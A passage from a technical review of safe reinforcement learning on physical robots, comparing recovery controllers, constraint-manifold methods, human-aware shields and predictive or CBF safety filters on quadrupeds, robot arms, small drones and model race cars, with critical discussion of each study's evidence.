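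The criticism may matter less for the A1 trials, because the trigger depended on the robot's state and not on the proposed command. While the recovery controller was active, the learner's proposals had no effect on the outcome. In a basic policy-gradient update, their contribution should therefore average to zero, although it still adds noise.

### The missing run without protection

Like most of the results for constrained policies, the fall counts have no matching run without protection for comparison, because such a run could wreck the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues could include an unconstrained method in their arm tests because touching a printed obstacle only ended the episode.

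Yang and colleagues left most comparison methods out of the hardware trials because, they say, these methods could not collect the ten runs needed for one policy update without a fall. This suggests that the recovery controller prevented many falls, but they do not give a fall rate for the unprotected robot. The Google blog post includes a video clip of two-leg balancing without the recovery policy.

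Mao and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They switched the teacher off in the first and last of the 20 episodes, and report that by the end the student had learned to stay safe without it. Each episode without the teacher lasted only 15 seconds, too short to estimate how often the student would fall. Their version of Phy-DRL that kept learning on the robot also provides a comparison with an unprotected learner, but the lack of a teacher is not its only difference from Real-DRL.

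The protected runs were also short. If falls occurred at a constant rate, 74 minutes without a fall would rule out only rates above about 2.4 per hour at 95% confidence, and five minutes would rule out only those above 36 per hour. But the rate changes as the policy learns, so a first hour without falls does not guarantee that the next will be as safe.

In simulation, Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times. Training with a recovery controller led to 21 times fewer falls than ordinary PPO on a Unitree Go1, and 43 and 255 times fewer on two simpler robots. These counts exclude any falls needed to train the recovery controller, which was assumed to exist already. On the robot with the 43-fold reduction, 8.7% of recovery attempts still ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the robot with the 255-fold reduction.

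## Robot arms in a competition and beside people

An arm bolted to a table cannot fall, so it can train for hours without the recovery controllers that the quadrupeds needed. It can still drive its tool into the table, push a joint against its mechanical stop or hit someone standing nearby. Researchers have studied these dangers in laboratory trials and an international competition, and have used shields that stop the arm before it reaches a person.

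### Turning every command into a permitted one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) changes what the policy's output means, so that every output represents a permitted motion. A policy that tries random actions therefore explores only within the limits. A safety filter, by contrast, lets the policy propose any command and then corrects the unsafe ones. The paper's method, ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold), works in three steps.

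1. The engineer writes each limit as k(state) ≤ 0. The program adds the remaining margin μ, so that k + μ = 0. The combinations of state and margin that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold.
2. At each control step, the program finds the directions that run along this surface. Motion in these directions keeps k + μ at zero.
3. The policy's output sets how fast the robot moves in each direction.

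The margin must also stay positive. The program makes its rate of change proportional to α(μ), a function that is zero when the margin is zero, so the margin shrinks ever more slowly and never runs out. For a tool moving straight towards the edge of a table, this gives

speed towards the edge = commanded speed × α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²)

Suppose α(μ) = 10μ, with μ in metres. A command of 1 m/s then produces 0.95 m/s at 30 cm from the edge, 0.45 m/s at 5 cm and 0.10 m/s at 1 cm. In this simple case the tool also moves away from the edge more slowly than commanded, whereas a CBF restricts only the approach.

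The engineer chooses how sharply α rises. In a simulated test with one obstacle, the robot never collided during training at any setting, but at the gentlest setting it was too cautious to reach its target in time. A steeper function interferes less but needs a faster control loop. With α(μ) = 100μ, the tool still moves at 0.71 m/s when it is 1 cm from the edge. If the program recalculates only every 20 milliseconds, the tool travels 1.4 cm before the next correction and crosses the edge.

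The full control law also deals with motion that the policy did not command:

[robot command, margin command] = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu

Here u is the policy's output and the columns of B are the permitted directions. The first term cancels the drift ψ, which is the rate at which the robot would approach its limits without any command, for example because an obstacle is moving towards it. The error c measures how far the robot has strayed from the surface, and the second term pulls it back with strength λ. The matrix J describes how commands affect the limits, and its pseudo-inverse J⁺ gives the smallest command with the required effect.

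Unlike a QP, this calculation needs no search and always returns a command. If no command can satisfy every limit, the result is only a best approximation, and the robot may break a limit. Liu and colleagues proved that the robot stays within its limits if the model is exact and the motors can always carry out at least one permitted command. For a seven-joint arm, the proof doesn't cover cases where the arm reaches more than seven limits at once. If the model has errors, the proof only bounds the size of the violation. For example, if the model misjudges the tool's speed by up to 5 cm/s and λ is 10 per second, the tool could pass the table edge by up to 5 mm.

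In a simulated drone test, training with ATACOM was safer than with a CBF filter and handled disturbances better. The group says this is because a QP changes a command only after a violation. But a CBF filter like the one on the Kinova arm slows a joint before it reaches its limit, so the result may depend on how the group set up the comparison.

### Learning to strike a puck

The hardware test was air hockey. A seven-joint KUKA iiwa arm had to use a mallet to hit a puck across an air-cushioned table into the opposite goal. Its 21 constraints covered the joint angles, the position and height of the mallet, and the height of the elbow and wrist above the table.

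The policy chose joint speeds 50 times a second. The program blended each new action with the previous one to smooth the motion, then turned the result into a short path. A PD controller followed this path by adjusting the torques 1,000 times a second. In simulation with an accurate model, the robot broke at least one limit in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because 50 actions a second is slow for this method and the arm did not follow its path exactly.

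In simulation, Liu and colleagues also varied the model's speed limit. When they set it below the arm's true maximum, violations generally became rarer, but the puck moved more slowly and the robot scored less often. When they set it above the true maximum, ATACOM commanded speeds that the arm could not reach. The lower-level controller capped these commands, so the arm no longer followed the permitted directions and broke its limits more often.

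The policy trained in simulation for about 3 million steps, which would have taken over 100 hours on the real arm. It then had to transfer to the robot:

| Controller | Tested on | Success rate | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before further training | Simulation | 87% | – |
| Policy before further training | Real arm | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Policy after 3,000 more episodes | Real arm | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
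| Conventional planner | Real arm | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

The arm could still hit the puck hard, but small errors in its motion and in the simulated puck sent the shots off target. Liu and colleagues therefore continued training on the robot for about 24 hours. A second arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt.

Simply restarting the learning algorithm would have ruined the policy, because the value function from simulation gave misleading predictions on the real table. The group first recorded 100 episodes with the policy frozen and used them to correct the value function. They also reduced the influence of outlying measurements and updated the networks only between episodes so that the calculations would not delay the arm. Even so, the policy was worse after 500 episodes than at the start. It later learned to allow for uneven airflow, which made the puck drift more on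 the right side of the table.

Each evaluation on the arm used 100 shots, so the improvement from 12% to 71% is far too large to be chance, although it comes from a single training run. The comparison with the planner is less fair, because Liu and colleagues had designed the planner for maximum puck speed, while the policy's reward put accuracy first.

The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on learning. The reported maximum violation was close to zero, but it covers only the evaluation rounds, not the training episodes between them, when the policy was exploring. One arm completed 3,000 of those training episodes, which suggests that exploration did no serious damage. As in most of the quadruped trials, no unprotected policy was trained on the robot for comparison.

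Kicki, Tateo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for the same task that plans a whole movement as a smooth curve, so a program can check the entire path before the arm moves. They trained it with a Lagrangian method that gives each constraint its own weight.

Kicki and colleagues report that their method outperformed several safe learning methods, including ATACOM, and they also ran it on the real air-hockey arm. But they penalise violations only on the average path the network outputs, not on the random variations sampled during training. They therefore advise using the average path on a real robot and, when learning there, skipping any variation that would break the limits too badly.

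### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

The air-hockey group also organised a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages: separate skills in simulation, full games in simulation, and games on real robots for the top three teams. Teams developed their controllers in an idealised simulator. The organisers then scored the controllers in a second simulator with sensor noise, lost puck tracking, disturbances to the puck and errors in the arm model. Each team could try the second simulator once a day and download the data.

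In the first stage, the organisers divided play into 10-second episodes and gave penalty points for each type of violation that occurred in an episode. Moving the mallet outside the table's bounds or away from table height added 3 points, exceeding a joint's position limit added 2, and exceeding its speed limit added 1. Taking longer than 20 milliseconds to choose an action added between 0.5 and 2 points. Entries with up to 500 points over 1,000 episodes counted as "deployable", and those with up to 1,500 as "improvable". A "deployable" controller could therefore move the mallet out of bounds in about one episode in six.

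Eleven teams and two of the organisers' own controllers appear in the results, of which these are a selection. All the figures come from simulation, and the last column gives each entry's worst penalty score on any task:

| Entry | Method | Hit | Defend | Prepare a shot | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | MPC with learned parts | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Separate learned skills | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 341 |
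| SpaceR | One learned policy for the whole game | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 221 |
| RL3_polimi | Learned skills and tuned rules | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 920 |
| Organisers' planner | Planning and optimisation | 12.8% | 25.4% | 66.3% | 352.5 |
| Organisers' ATACOM policy | Learned, with ATACOM | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 33 |
| Kalash Jain | – | 0% | 19.5% | 8.3% | 0 |

The policy trained with ATACOM kept violations far below those of the stronger players but played only moderately well. The one entry without penalties never scored in the hitting task. The RL3_polimi team also used ATACOM for some skills. Liu and colleagues attribute the team's penalties to automatically tuned rule-based controllers that failed in unfamiliar conditions.

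Policies trained with penalties in the reward respected the limits in familiar situations but could fail badly elsewhere. Teams that added conventional robotics components followed the limits better. One such component was inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles needed for a given mallet position.

Constraint violations also decided matches in the second stage. Seven teams played 15-minute games, and a controller was considered "non-deployable" if it incurred more than 135 penalty points in a game. In the first round, Air-HocKIT outscored AJoy by 57 to 2 but lost the match because a faulty policy had incurred 238.5 penalty points. After the team corrected the fault, its penalties fell to between 3 and 17 points a game. GXU-LIPE scored 92 goals and conceded 49 over the tournament, but won none of its 11 matches because it exceeded the 135-point limit in every game. AJoy won five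 matches despite scoring 10 goals and conceding 357.

AiRLIHockey won all 11 of its matches, with SpaceR second and Air-HocKIT third. Even the winner received 54 to 78 penalty points in every match, exceeding the 45-point limit for a "deployable" controller. The organisers therefore could not rely on the controllers alone to protect the real arms.

### From the simulated table to the real one

The three finalists used very different methods. AiRLIHockey used learning mainly to predict the puck's motion and to choose shooting angles quickly, and used conventional optimisation to plan and control the arm's movement. SpaceR trained one policy by having it play against itself, with rewards based only on goals and faults. The policy chose a position on the table, which inverse kinematics converted into joint angles. Air-HocKIT trained separate skills and used hand-written rules to switch between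 them.

Before the real games, the organisers adjusted each controller by hand and added several layers of protection:

- A gas spring, a flexible joint and a foam core let the mallet give way when it pressed against the table.
- A program checked each action for collisions with the table and for speeds or accelerations that the arm could not achieve.
- Inverse kinematics corrected small errors in the mallet's height.
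- Each action became a 100-millisecond path, although a new one normally arrived after 20 milliseconds, so that the arm would not jerk if the next action was late.
- If the mallet flipped over, the program lifted it and returned the arm to its starting position. In rarer emergencies, play stopped and both robots returned to their starting positions.

Liu and colleagues call the added layer essential because measurement, computation and execution delayed each action by about 40 milliseconds. The policies had been trained without this delay, so a movement that was safe in simulation could be unsafe on the robot.

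The arms completed two full games, with minor problems such as flipped mallets and incorrectly detected goals. Every team played considerably worse than in simulation, and most goals followed a mistake in controlling or defending the puck. The real-robot stage did not count towards the final ranking because it required so much help from the organisers.

These games show that learned controllers can play a fast game on real arms with an added protective layer. They do not show whether the controllers were safe without that layer, because the retrospective does not report how often it intervened. The retrospective also claims that the modified simulator closely predicts real performance, but the evidence is weak. Two games among three finalists, all hand-tuned, can give only a rough indication, and the drop in every team's performance is evidence against the claim.

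### Stopping before a person arrives

Unlike a table edge, a person can move towards the arm. Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM in simulation with ten obstacles that circled at up to the robot's own top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of runs when it was given the obstacles' exact speeds, 64% when it estimated the speeds from noisy position measurements, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Protection based on a person's current motion therefore depends heavily on how well the robot measures that motion.

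In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) use a shield that accounts for everywhere a person could be by the time the arm has stopped, instead of predicting what the person will do.

1. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy chooses new joint angles, at most 0.4 radians (about 23°) from the current ones. A planner calculates a path to them.
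2. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield takes the next short step of that path and adds a braking movement that ends in a complete stop.
3. It calculates the space that the person could reach before the arm stops, and the space that the arm would sweep through. It represents both with capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm takes the short step. If they do, the arm follows the braking movement that the shield approved one step earlier.

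The arm starts at rest and always has an approved way to stop, so the guarantee carries over from one step to the next. The check takes about 0.5 milliseconds on average. Running the check so often also lets the arm work closer to people, because the shield never has to approve a whole 200-millisecond action in advance.

The guarantee is that the arm will be stationary before any contact, but a person can still walk into the stopped arm.

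### Speed, sensing and braking

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. The first is that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, a value from an international standard on placing safety devices around machines. The second is that sensors locate all the person's joints to within a known error. Thumm and Althoff suggest motion capture. Light curtains, which detect when someone breaks a beam, would also work but would make the arm more cautious. The third is that the arm brakes as hard as its manufacturer specifies and follows the planned movement exactly.

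With the published settings, a joint turning at its maximum of 2 rad/s can brake at 10 rad/s², but the braking takes a moment to reach that rate, so the joint needs about 0.23 seconds to stop. Under these assumptions, a hand can move 45 cm in that time, and a point on the arm 80 cm from the joint would travel another 18 cm. The shield would therefore need to start braking while the hand was still about 63 cm away, plus an allowance for measurement error.

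At the gentler limits used for normal movement, stopping would take 1.1 seconds, and a person's hand could move about 2.3 m in that time. The arm can therefore work near a person only because it can brake hard. Moving slowly also helps, since a joint turning at 0.5 rad/s stops in 0.08 seconds, during which a hand can move 15 cm.

By the same figures, the shield allows too little distance if an assumption fails. A hand moving at 3 m/s covers 68 cm while the arm stops from full speed, 23 cm more than the shield allows for. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 8 rad/s², a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 9 cm farther before the arm stops. In either case, the arm may still be moving when it touches the person.

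Failures in sensing may be harder to bound. If the cameras lose sight of a hand behind the person's body or the robot arm, the measurement error no longer has a known limit, and the shield's guarantee depends on that limit. In the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, simulated loss of puck tracking was one of the two disturbances that most reduced success, while errors in the arm model had little effect.

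### Simulated encounters with a recorded person

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench. They shifted the recording by up to 20 cm and varied its start time so that the policy could not memorise it.

In about 20% of training episodes with random goals, the unshielded arm hit the person while it was moving. The shielded arm never did. By the end of training, both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. With the shield, about 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

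In a second test, the person always stood in the arm's most direct path. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter during the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. One likely reason is that each collision ended the episode, so the policy had little experience of the rest of the task. The shielded arm learned to move around the person.

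These results are good evidence that the shield works as designed and can help a policy learn, but they cannot show whether real people, cameras and brakes stay within the assumed limits.

### Reducing emergency stops

Frequent hard braking is uncomfortable for people, strains the arm and delays the task. The simplest remedy is to penalise the policy for each intervention, as in the training runs on the Unitree A1.

 

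Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found it hard to set a penalty for shield interventions. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy avoided interventions regardless of the effect on its task, which it performed much worse.

They therefore check each action before the arm starts it. The program simulates the whole action followed by a stop, instead of only the next short step. If the person could get in the way, the program changes the action in one of two ways:

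- Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes the check.
- Proactive projection looks for a safe point as far as possible along the line towards the intended position.

If neither finds a safe action, the program uses a neutral one, such as not moving. The original shield keeps running, so a poor replacement can waste time but does not weaken the guarantee.

The earlier check has to allow for everything the person could do during the full action, and a hand moving at 2 m/s covers an extra 40 cm in 200 milliseconds. The program will therefore reject some actions that the original shield would have let the arm begin and perhaps complete.

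Thumm and colleagues compared both methods with constrained training in which each emergency stop counted as a cost. They report that their methods, when combined with the shield, led to no safety violations and few emergency stops, and that the policies still performed well. They also demonstrated the approach on a physical six-joint arm near a person. They argue that the shield bridges the sim-to-real gap because its calculations include measurement errors, delays and disturbances. This argument holds only if the real errors stay within the ranges the engineer entered.

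### Tasks that require contact

A shield that always stops the arm before contact prevents it from handing someone an object. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, added a second mode for such tasks. When contact is possible, the arm slows to 5 mm/s instead of stopping, which they say makes the contact painless. At that speed, the arm needs 20 seconds to move 10 cm. They plan to add a controller that lets the arm yield when someone pushes against it.

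Human-Robot Gym is a set of eight simulated tasks with the shield built in, so researchers can compare learning methods under the same protection. The simulated people follow motion-capture recordings, 8 to 15 per task. When a person has to wait for the robot, the program plays part of the recording back and forth at varying speeds. Researchers can also add sensor noise and delays.

Thumm and colleagues tested six tasks in simulation. The policies learned to reach for targets and to pick up and place objects, but they were less successful at lifting an object with a person and at handing one to them. None of the methods learned to take an object from a person or to build a stack together with a person. The shield can therefore keep training safe even when the policy fails to learn the task.

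In the lifting task, policies trained on seven of the nine recordings did only slightly worse on the other two. This suggests the policies had not memorised particular movements, but all nine recordings came from the same staged task. People who are distracted, surprised or deliberately testing the robot may behave quite differently.

Thumm and colleagues cite the earlier demonstration on the physical arm as a successful deployment of a policy trained in Human-Robot Gym, but they don't report the number of trials, emergency stops or contacts. Readers would also need measurements of how fast the people moved, how often the sensors lost them and how long the arm took to stop, because the guarantee depends on all three.

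## Flight tests on small drones

A drone has to keep controlling its motors to stay in the air, so its safety filter needs a way to keep it flying safely, whereas a robot arm can lock its joints when its shield detects danger. The flights covered here all took place indoors with versions of the Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone with four rotors weighing about 28 g. Motion-capture cameras measured its position.

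### A filter that plans ahead

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a predictive safety filter. At every control step, an optimiser searches for a short sequence of commands that meets two conditions:

- The predicted path stays within the limits, even with the largest model error the filter allows for.
- The path ends in a set of states where a simple, hand-tuned controller can keep the drone safe from then on.

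The optimiser picks the qualifying sequence whose first commands are closest to the policy's output. The drone executes only the first command, and the optimiser then starts again. The gameplay filter for quadrupeds also predicted ahead, but it tested a single fallback controller instead of searching for a safe sequence of commands.

Sometimes no sequence meets the conditions, so the group softened the limits. The optimiser can then break them, with a large penalty, instead of returning no answer. This made the real flights possible, but it also means a drone can leave the permitted area while the filter is on.

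### Three changes to training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to training in simulation, to stop the policy from pushing repeatedly against the filter and making the flight jerky:

1. **Filtering the actions.** The simulated drone executes the filtered command. The learning algorithm, PPO, stores the command that the policy proposed, as in Recovery RL.
2. **Penalising corrections.** The policy loses α times the squared size of each correction from its reward.
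3. **Resetting to safe states.** The program draws a random starting state and checks whether the filter can find a safe path from it. If not, it draws another.

The first two changes resemble CBF-RL, but here the filter stays on after training. In simulation, using all three changes together gave the highest reward and the fewest violations during training. Standard training needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a total reward of 200 out of 250, but each step with the three changes took five times as long to compute. Two established constrained-training methods, including Constrained Policy Optimization, did not learn the task.

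### A figure of eight in 15 seconds

In the hardware test, the drone had to fly a 2 m figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. It had to stay within 0.95 m of the centre in each horizontal direction, below 2 m/s, and within about 14° of level. The limits suggest that 2 m is the full length of the figure. If so, its ends lay 5 cm outside the permitted area, and the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking the position limit.

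The policies had trained in a simulator that reproduces the drone's internal software as well as its motion, with domain randomisation and added noise. They output target roll and pitch angles 25 times a second, and the drone's own controller followed them. The reward at each step was exp(−2 × distance²), where distance is measured in metres from the reference point. An error of 10 cm gives a reward of 0.98, and 50 cm gives 0.61. A perfect flight scores 375 in total.

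The filter was on in all the flights in this table, which gives averages over five flights for each training method. The last column comes from simulation:

| Training method | Reward in flight | Rate of change of commands in flight | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Standard, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
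| Filtered, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report up to 20% more reward and up to 35% smoother commands than with standard training, but these maximums come from two different policies. The policy with α = 1 earned 20% more reward and gave 16% smoother commands, while the policy with α = 10 earned 16% more reward and gave 35% smoother commands.

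The advantage of training with the filter over a plain penalty for violations is much less certain. The best filtered policy earned 1.4% more reward, and a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09. Its commands also changed 39% faster. The flights therefore show that a policy should learn about its limits in some way before it flies behind a filter, but not that it has to train with the filter.

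The paper does not report how often the real drone broke a limit or how often the filter corrected a command. The group had flown the standard policies without the filter to collect data for the filter's model, but did not report the rewards or violations from those flights. The hardware test therefore shows how well the drone flew with the filter, but not how much safer the filter made it.

The model was also less accurate on the real drone. Its largest one-step prediction error was 0.1267, about six times the 0.0205 in the group's main simulation. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because each combines positions, speeds and angles, and the tests used different models and control rates. The group found many outliers and set the filter's error allowance at 0.0515, less than half the largest error. The filter's guarantee holds only if no error exceeds the allowance, so it did not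 strictly apply to these flights. A larger allowance would have left the drone less room to fly.

### Whether filtering costs performance

The simulated trials compared the same policies with the filter on and off. They used a faster figure of eight, flown once in 5 seconds, with a maximum reward of 250:

| Training method, tested in simulation | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 |
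| Standard, smallest penalty for violations | 229.0 | 208.3 |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 31.2 | 214.1 |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Adding the filter to a standard policy after training reduced its reward by about 10%. Training with the filter recovered part of this loss, but the best filtered result was still 6.5% below the best unfiltered one. But the unfiltered policies earned their reward partly by breaking the limits, since the reference path ran outside them. The simulated drone did not break the limits in testing while the filter was on.

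With α = 1, the policy came to depend on the filter and flew very badly without it. With α = 10, it earned the same reward with or without the filter, but still broke limits when the filter was off.

The theorem by Oh and colleagues makes a fairer comparison, with the best policy that never breaks a limit. A policy trained behind a perfect filter can match it because the filter rules out no safe behaviour, and the policy gains nothing by proposing an unsafe command that the filter will replace. The proof also shows that a learning algorithm which converges without a filter will converge with one. It relies on these main assumptions:

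- Every training run starts in the largest possible safe set.
- The robot's dynamics, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it stays on after training.

The Crazyflie tests approximately met the first assumption, through the safe resets, but did not meet the last one. The error allowance made the filter block some safe commands, while the softened limits could let unsafe ones through. The filter also used a model fitted to simulated data during training and one fitted to real data during flight, so the policy did not fly with exactly the same filter it had trained with. The theorem does not cover how much training a policy needs.

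Even so, the flights are consistent with one of its implications, that a policy can earn the highest safe reward without a penalty for corrections. Raising the penalty from α = 0.1 to α = 10 made the commands smoother but slightly reduced the reward.

In simulated tests by Oh and colleagues, only a filter that simulated each command ahead of time prevented all violations during training. A second filter, based on a learned safety value function, allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. Policies trained with either filter performed as well as or better than those trained without one.

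### Six drones in a three-metre square

No filter can prevent every collision if disturbances have no upper limit. Gaussian noise, for example, always leaves a small chance of an error large enough to cause one. A designer can only limit the probability of a collision, as a chance constraint does.

Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, used chance constraints to fly six Crazyflies at the same height among seven round obstacles. They trained the policy in simulation with only one drone, because training several together is harder and may not converge. On the real drones, a central computer ran the policy for each drone and predicted its path over the next second. A single quadratic program then changed the six plans as little as possible to satisfy the constraints. The drones received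 new target positions ten times a second.

Each constraint turns a probability into a distance. Two drones, for example, must satisfy

predicted distance ≥ 2 × drone radius + z × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, and z depends on the accepted risk. The group allowed a 1% risk for each pair over ten planned steps, or 0.1% per step, which gives z ≈ 3.1. They set the measurement error of each drone at 1 cm, so σ is about 1.4 cm for a pair and the margin is 4.4 cm. The margin grows for later steps because the prediction becomes less certain.

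The 1% limit applies to each constraint separately. Six drones form 15 pairs with each other and 42 pairs with the obstacles, and each drone also has to stay inside the square. Together, these 63 constraints allow up to a 63% risk of a violation in each one-second plan. The real risk should be far lower because most of the drones and obstacles are far apart, but the guarantee offers little assurance for a whole flight.

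Motion capture is very accurate, so the group added Gaussian noise to the measured positions of the drones and obstacles. This noise had exactly the form and size that the filter assumed. The flights therefore tested whether the calculation works on real drones, but not whether the filter can handle a sensor that drifts or loses track of a drone.

Safaoui and colleagues show two flights, both with the filter on. In one, the learned policy guided the drones, and all six reached their goals in about 21 seconds. In the other, a simple controller steered each drone straight to its goal, and one drone was still stuck between two obstacles after 70 seconds. No drones collided in either flight. The paper doesn't report the total number of flights or near-collisions, and it shows no flight without the filter. The comparison is therefore evidence that the learned policy chose better routes, but the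 filter's effect on collisions remains untested on hardware.

The filter took about 0.05 seconds to calculate each set of commands, half the time available. In 100 simulated trials, the drones completed the task 99 times with the learned policy and the filter. They completed it 92 times without the condition that each plan must end in a state from which the drones can avoid later collisions. A conventional planner succeeded 55 times without that condition and failed every time with it. These failures include numerical problems in the optimiser as well as collisions.

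### Obstacles on the path and a fan beside it

Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, tested a CBF filter on a single Crazyflie that followed a figure of eight around obstacles. Their CBF compares the drone's approach speed with the speed from which it can still brake:

h = √(2 × braking acceleration × remaining gap) − approach speed

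A drone that can brake at 2 m/s² and has 25 cm left before the safety distance may approach at up to 1 m/s, the speed at which h is zero. To counter disturbances, the filter adds an acceleration away from the obstacles, the direction that increases h fastest. The proof still allows the drone to pass slightly beyond the original boundary, by an amount that grows with the disturbance. It also assumes that the QP always has a solution.

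In simulation, all three obstacles were centred on the reference path, so a drone that followed it perfectly would hit them. Qi and colleagues ran 20 tests of each method with random disturbances. A policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty averaged seven collisions. They report zero collisions for the filtered policies "when outliers are excluded". Excluding outliers weakens the result considerably, because the outliers in a collision count are the runs with the most collisions.

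Qi and colleagues flew two policies on hardware, one trained with the filter and one without it, each with and without a fan blowing on the drone. They show one path for each of the four combinations and report that the drone avoided the obstacles every time. They do not give the wind speed or the number of flights, and they show no flight with the filter turned off. The reference path in their simulation takes 25 seconds per lap, compared with 7.5 seconds for the path Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew on hardware. The longer lap time gives the drone more time to correct errors.

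### Outside the motion-capture room

None of these drones had to find its position or detect obstacles with its own sensors. The obstacles were fixed, and the filters received the obstacles' positions from outside the drone. Onboard position estimates can drift steadily in one direction, but the six-drone filter is designed for random errors that average zero. A drift of 10 cm would be more than twice that filter's 4.4 cm margin between two drones.

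The fan produced the only wind in the tests, and no drone flew outdoors. Outdoor gusts can change strength and direction within a second, so a filter's allowance could be too small outdoors if it was set from indoor flights. Heavier drones would also respond differently to the same commands and do more damage in a crash.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) examined some of these missing conditions in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, but only in simulation. Their policy chooses from a fixed library of hover controllers rather than commanding the motors directly. The designer has certified these controllers in advance, so the drone needs no safety filter while it flies.

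Switching between two controllers can make a drone unstable even if each is stable on its own. Tsai and colleagues therefore certify every controller in the library with the same measure of error, V, which combines the errors in position, speed and other quantities into a single number. Each controller must keep V from rising above a chosen limit, so the drone stays within that limit whichever controller the policy selects, even while the policy is still learning.

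This certificate covers only the tracking errors, so it does not prevent collisions with obstacles. It also depends on an accurate model and on commands within the motors' limits. The simulations included wind, model errors, sensor noise and sensing delay, but the proof does not cover these conditions. Tsai and colleagues report no flights, so nobody has yet shown that the certificate holds on a physical drone.

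## Model cars on the track and full-size cars with a safety driver

Researchers drive model cars around indoor tracks, where a crash does little damage, so they can repeat laps, compare controllers and let a policy learn from its mistakes. Most of the controlled comparisons therefore come from model cars. Tests of full-size cars are more realistic because they take place on real roads at real speeds, but a safety driver takes over when a situation looks dangerous.

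Much of the model-car research uses F1TENTH, an open design about a tenth the size of a racing car, with a LiDAR and an onboard computer. The platform is now called RoboRacer (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025, *Advancing Autonomous Racing*). *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the platform, lists three lines of work that add a formal safety check to a learned policy. All three included tests on a physical car.

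### A table of safe states

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a policy directly on an F1TENTH car, starting from a randomly initialized network. The car drove at a constant 2 m/s, and the policy chose only the steering angle, ten times a second. A safety filter, which they call a supervisor, checked each choice in three steps.

1. It used a simple model to predict the car's position and heading one step later.
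2. It looked up that state in a precomputed table of safe states.
3. If the state was safe, the car executed the policy's command. If not, a pure pursuit controller, which steers towards a point ahead on the centre line, chose the steering angle.

To build the table, the group divided the track into 2.5 cm squares and the heading into 41 directions. The program starts with every state on the track. It then deletes any state where none of nine steering angles leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted.

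The car moves at a constant speed, so it can avoid a wall only by turning. If its axles are 33 cm apart, its tightest turn at the maximum steering angle of 0.4 radians has a radius of about 78 cm. A car pointing straight at a wall 50 cm ahead will therefore hit it whatever the policy does, so the program deletes that state.

The table has 65,600 entries per square metre of track. Including ten possible speeds would make it ten times larger, which is one reason the method suits slow driving at a fixed speed. The model also leaves out sideways slip, and the group doesn't describe any allowance for errors in the car's estimated position.

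The guarantee has another gap. The table shows that at least one steering angle keeps the car safe, but the supervisor applies the angle that pure pursuit chooses, which may be a different one. Evans and colleagues argue that steering towards the centre line always moves the car away from danger, but they do not prove that it keeps the car in the states the table marks as safe.

### Ten minutes of training on the car

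The policy's only reward was a penalty of 1 each time the supervisor intervened. After every 20 steps, the car stopped while the computer updated the network. Training took two laps, or about 800 steps, which amounted to roughly 80 seconds of driving and about ten minutes including the stops.

Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared this policy with one trained in simulation by ordinary reinforcement learning. All the lap figures come from the physical car:

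| | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 30,000 | About 800 |
| Lap time, training track | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Distance per lap, training track | 65.7 m | 61.6 m |
| Average steering angle, training track | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |
| Lap time, second track | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Distance per lap, second track | 18.8 m | 17.3 m |

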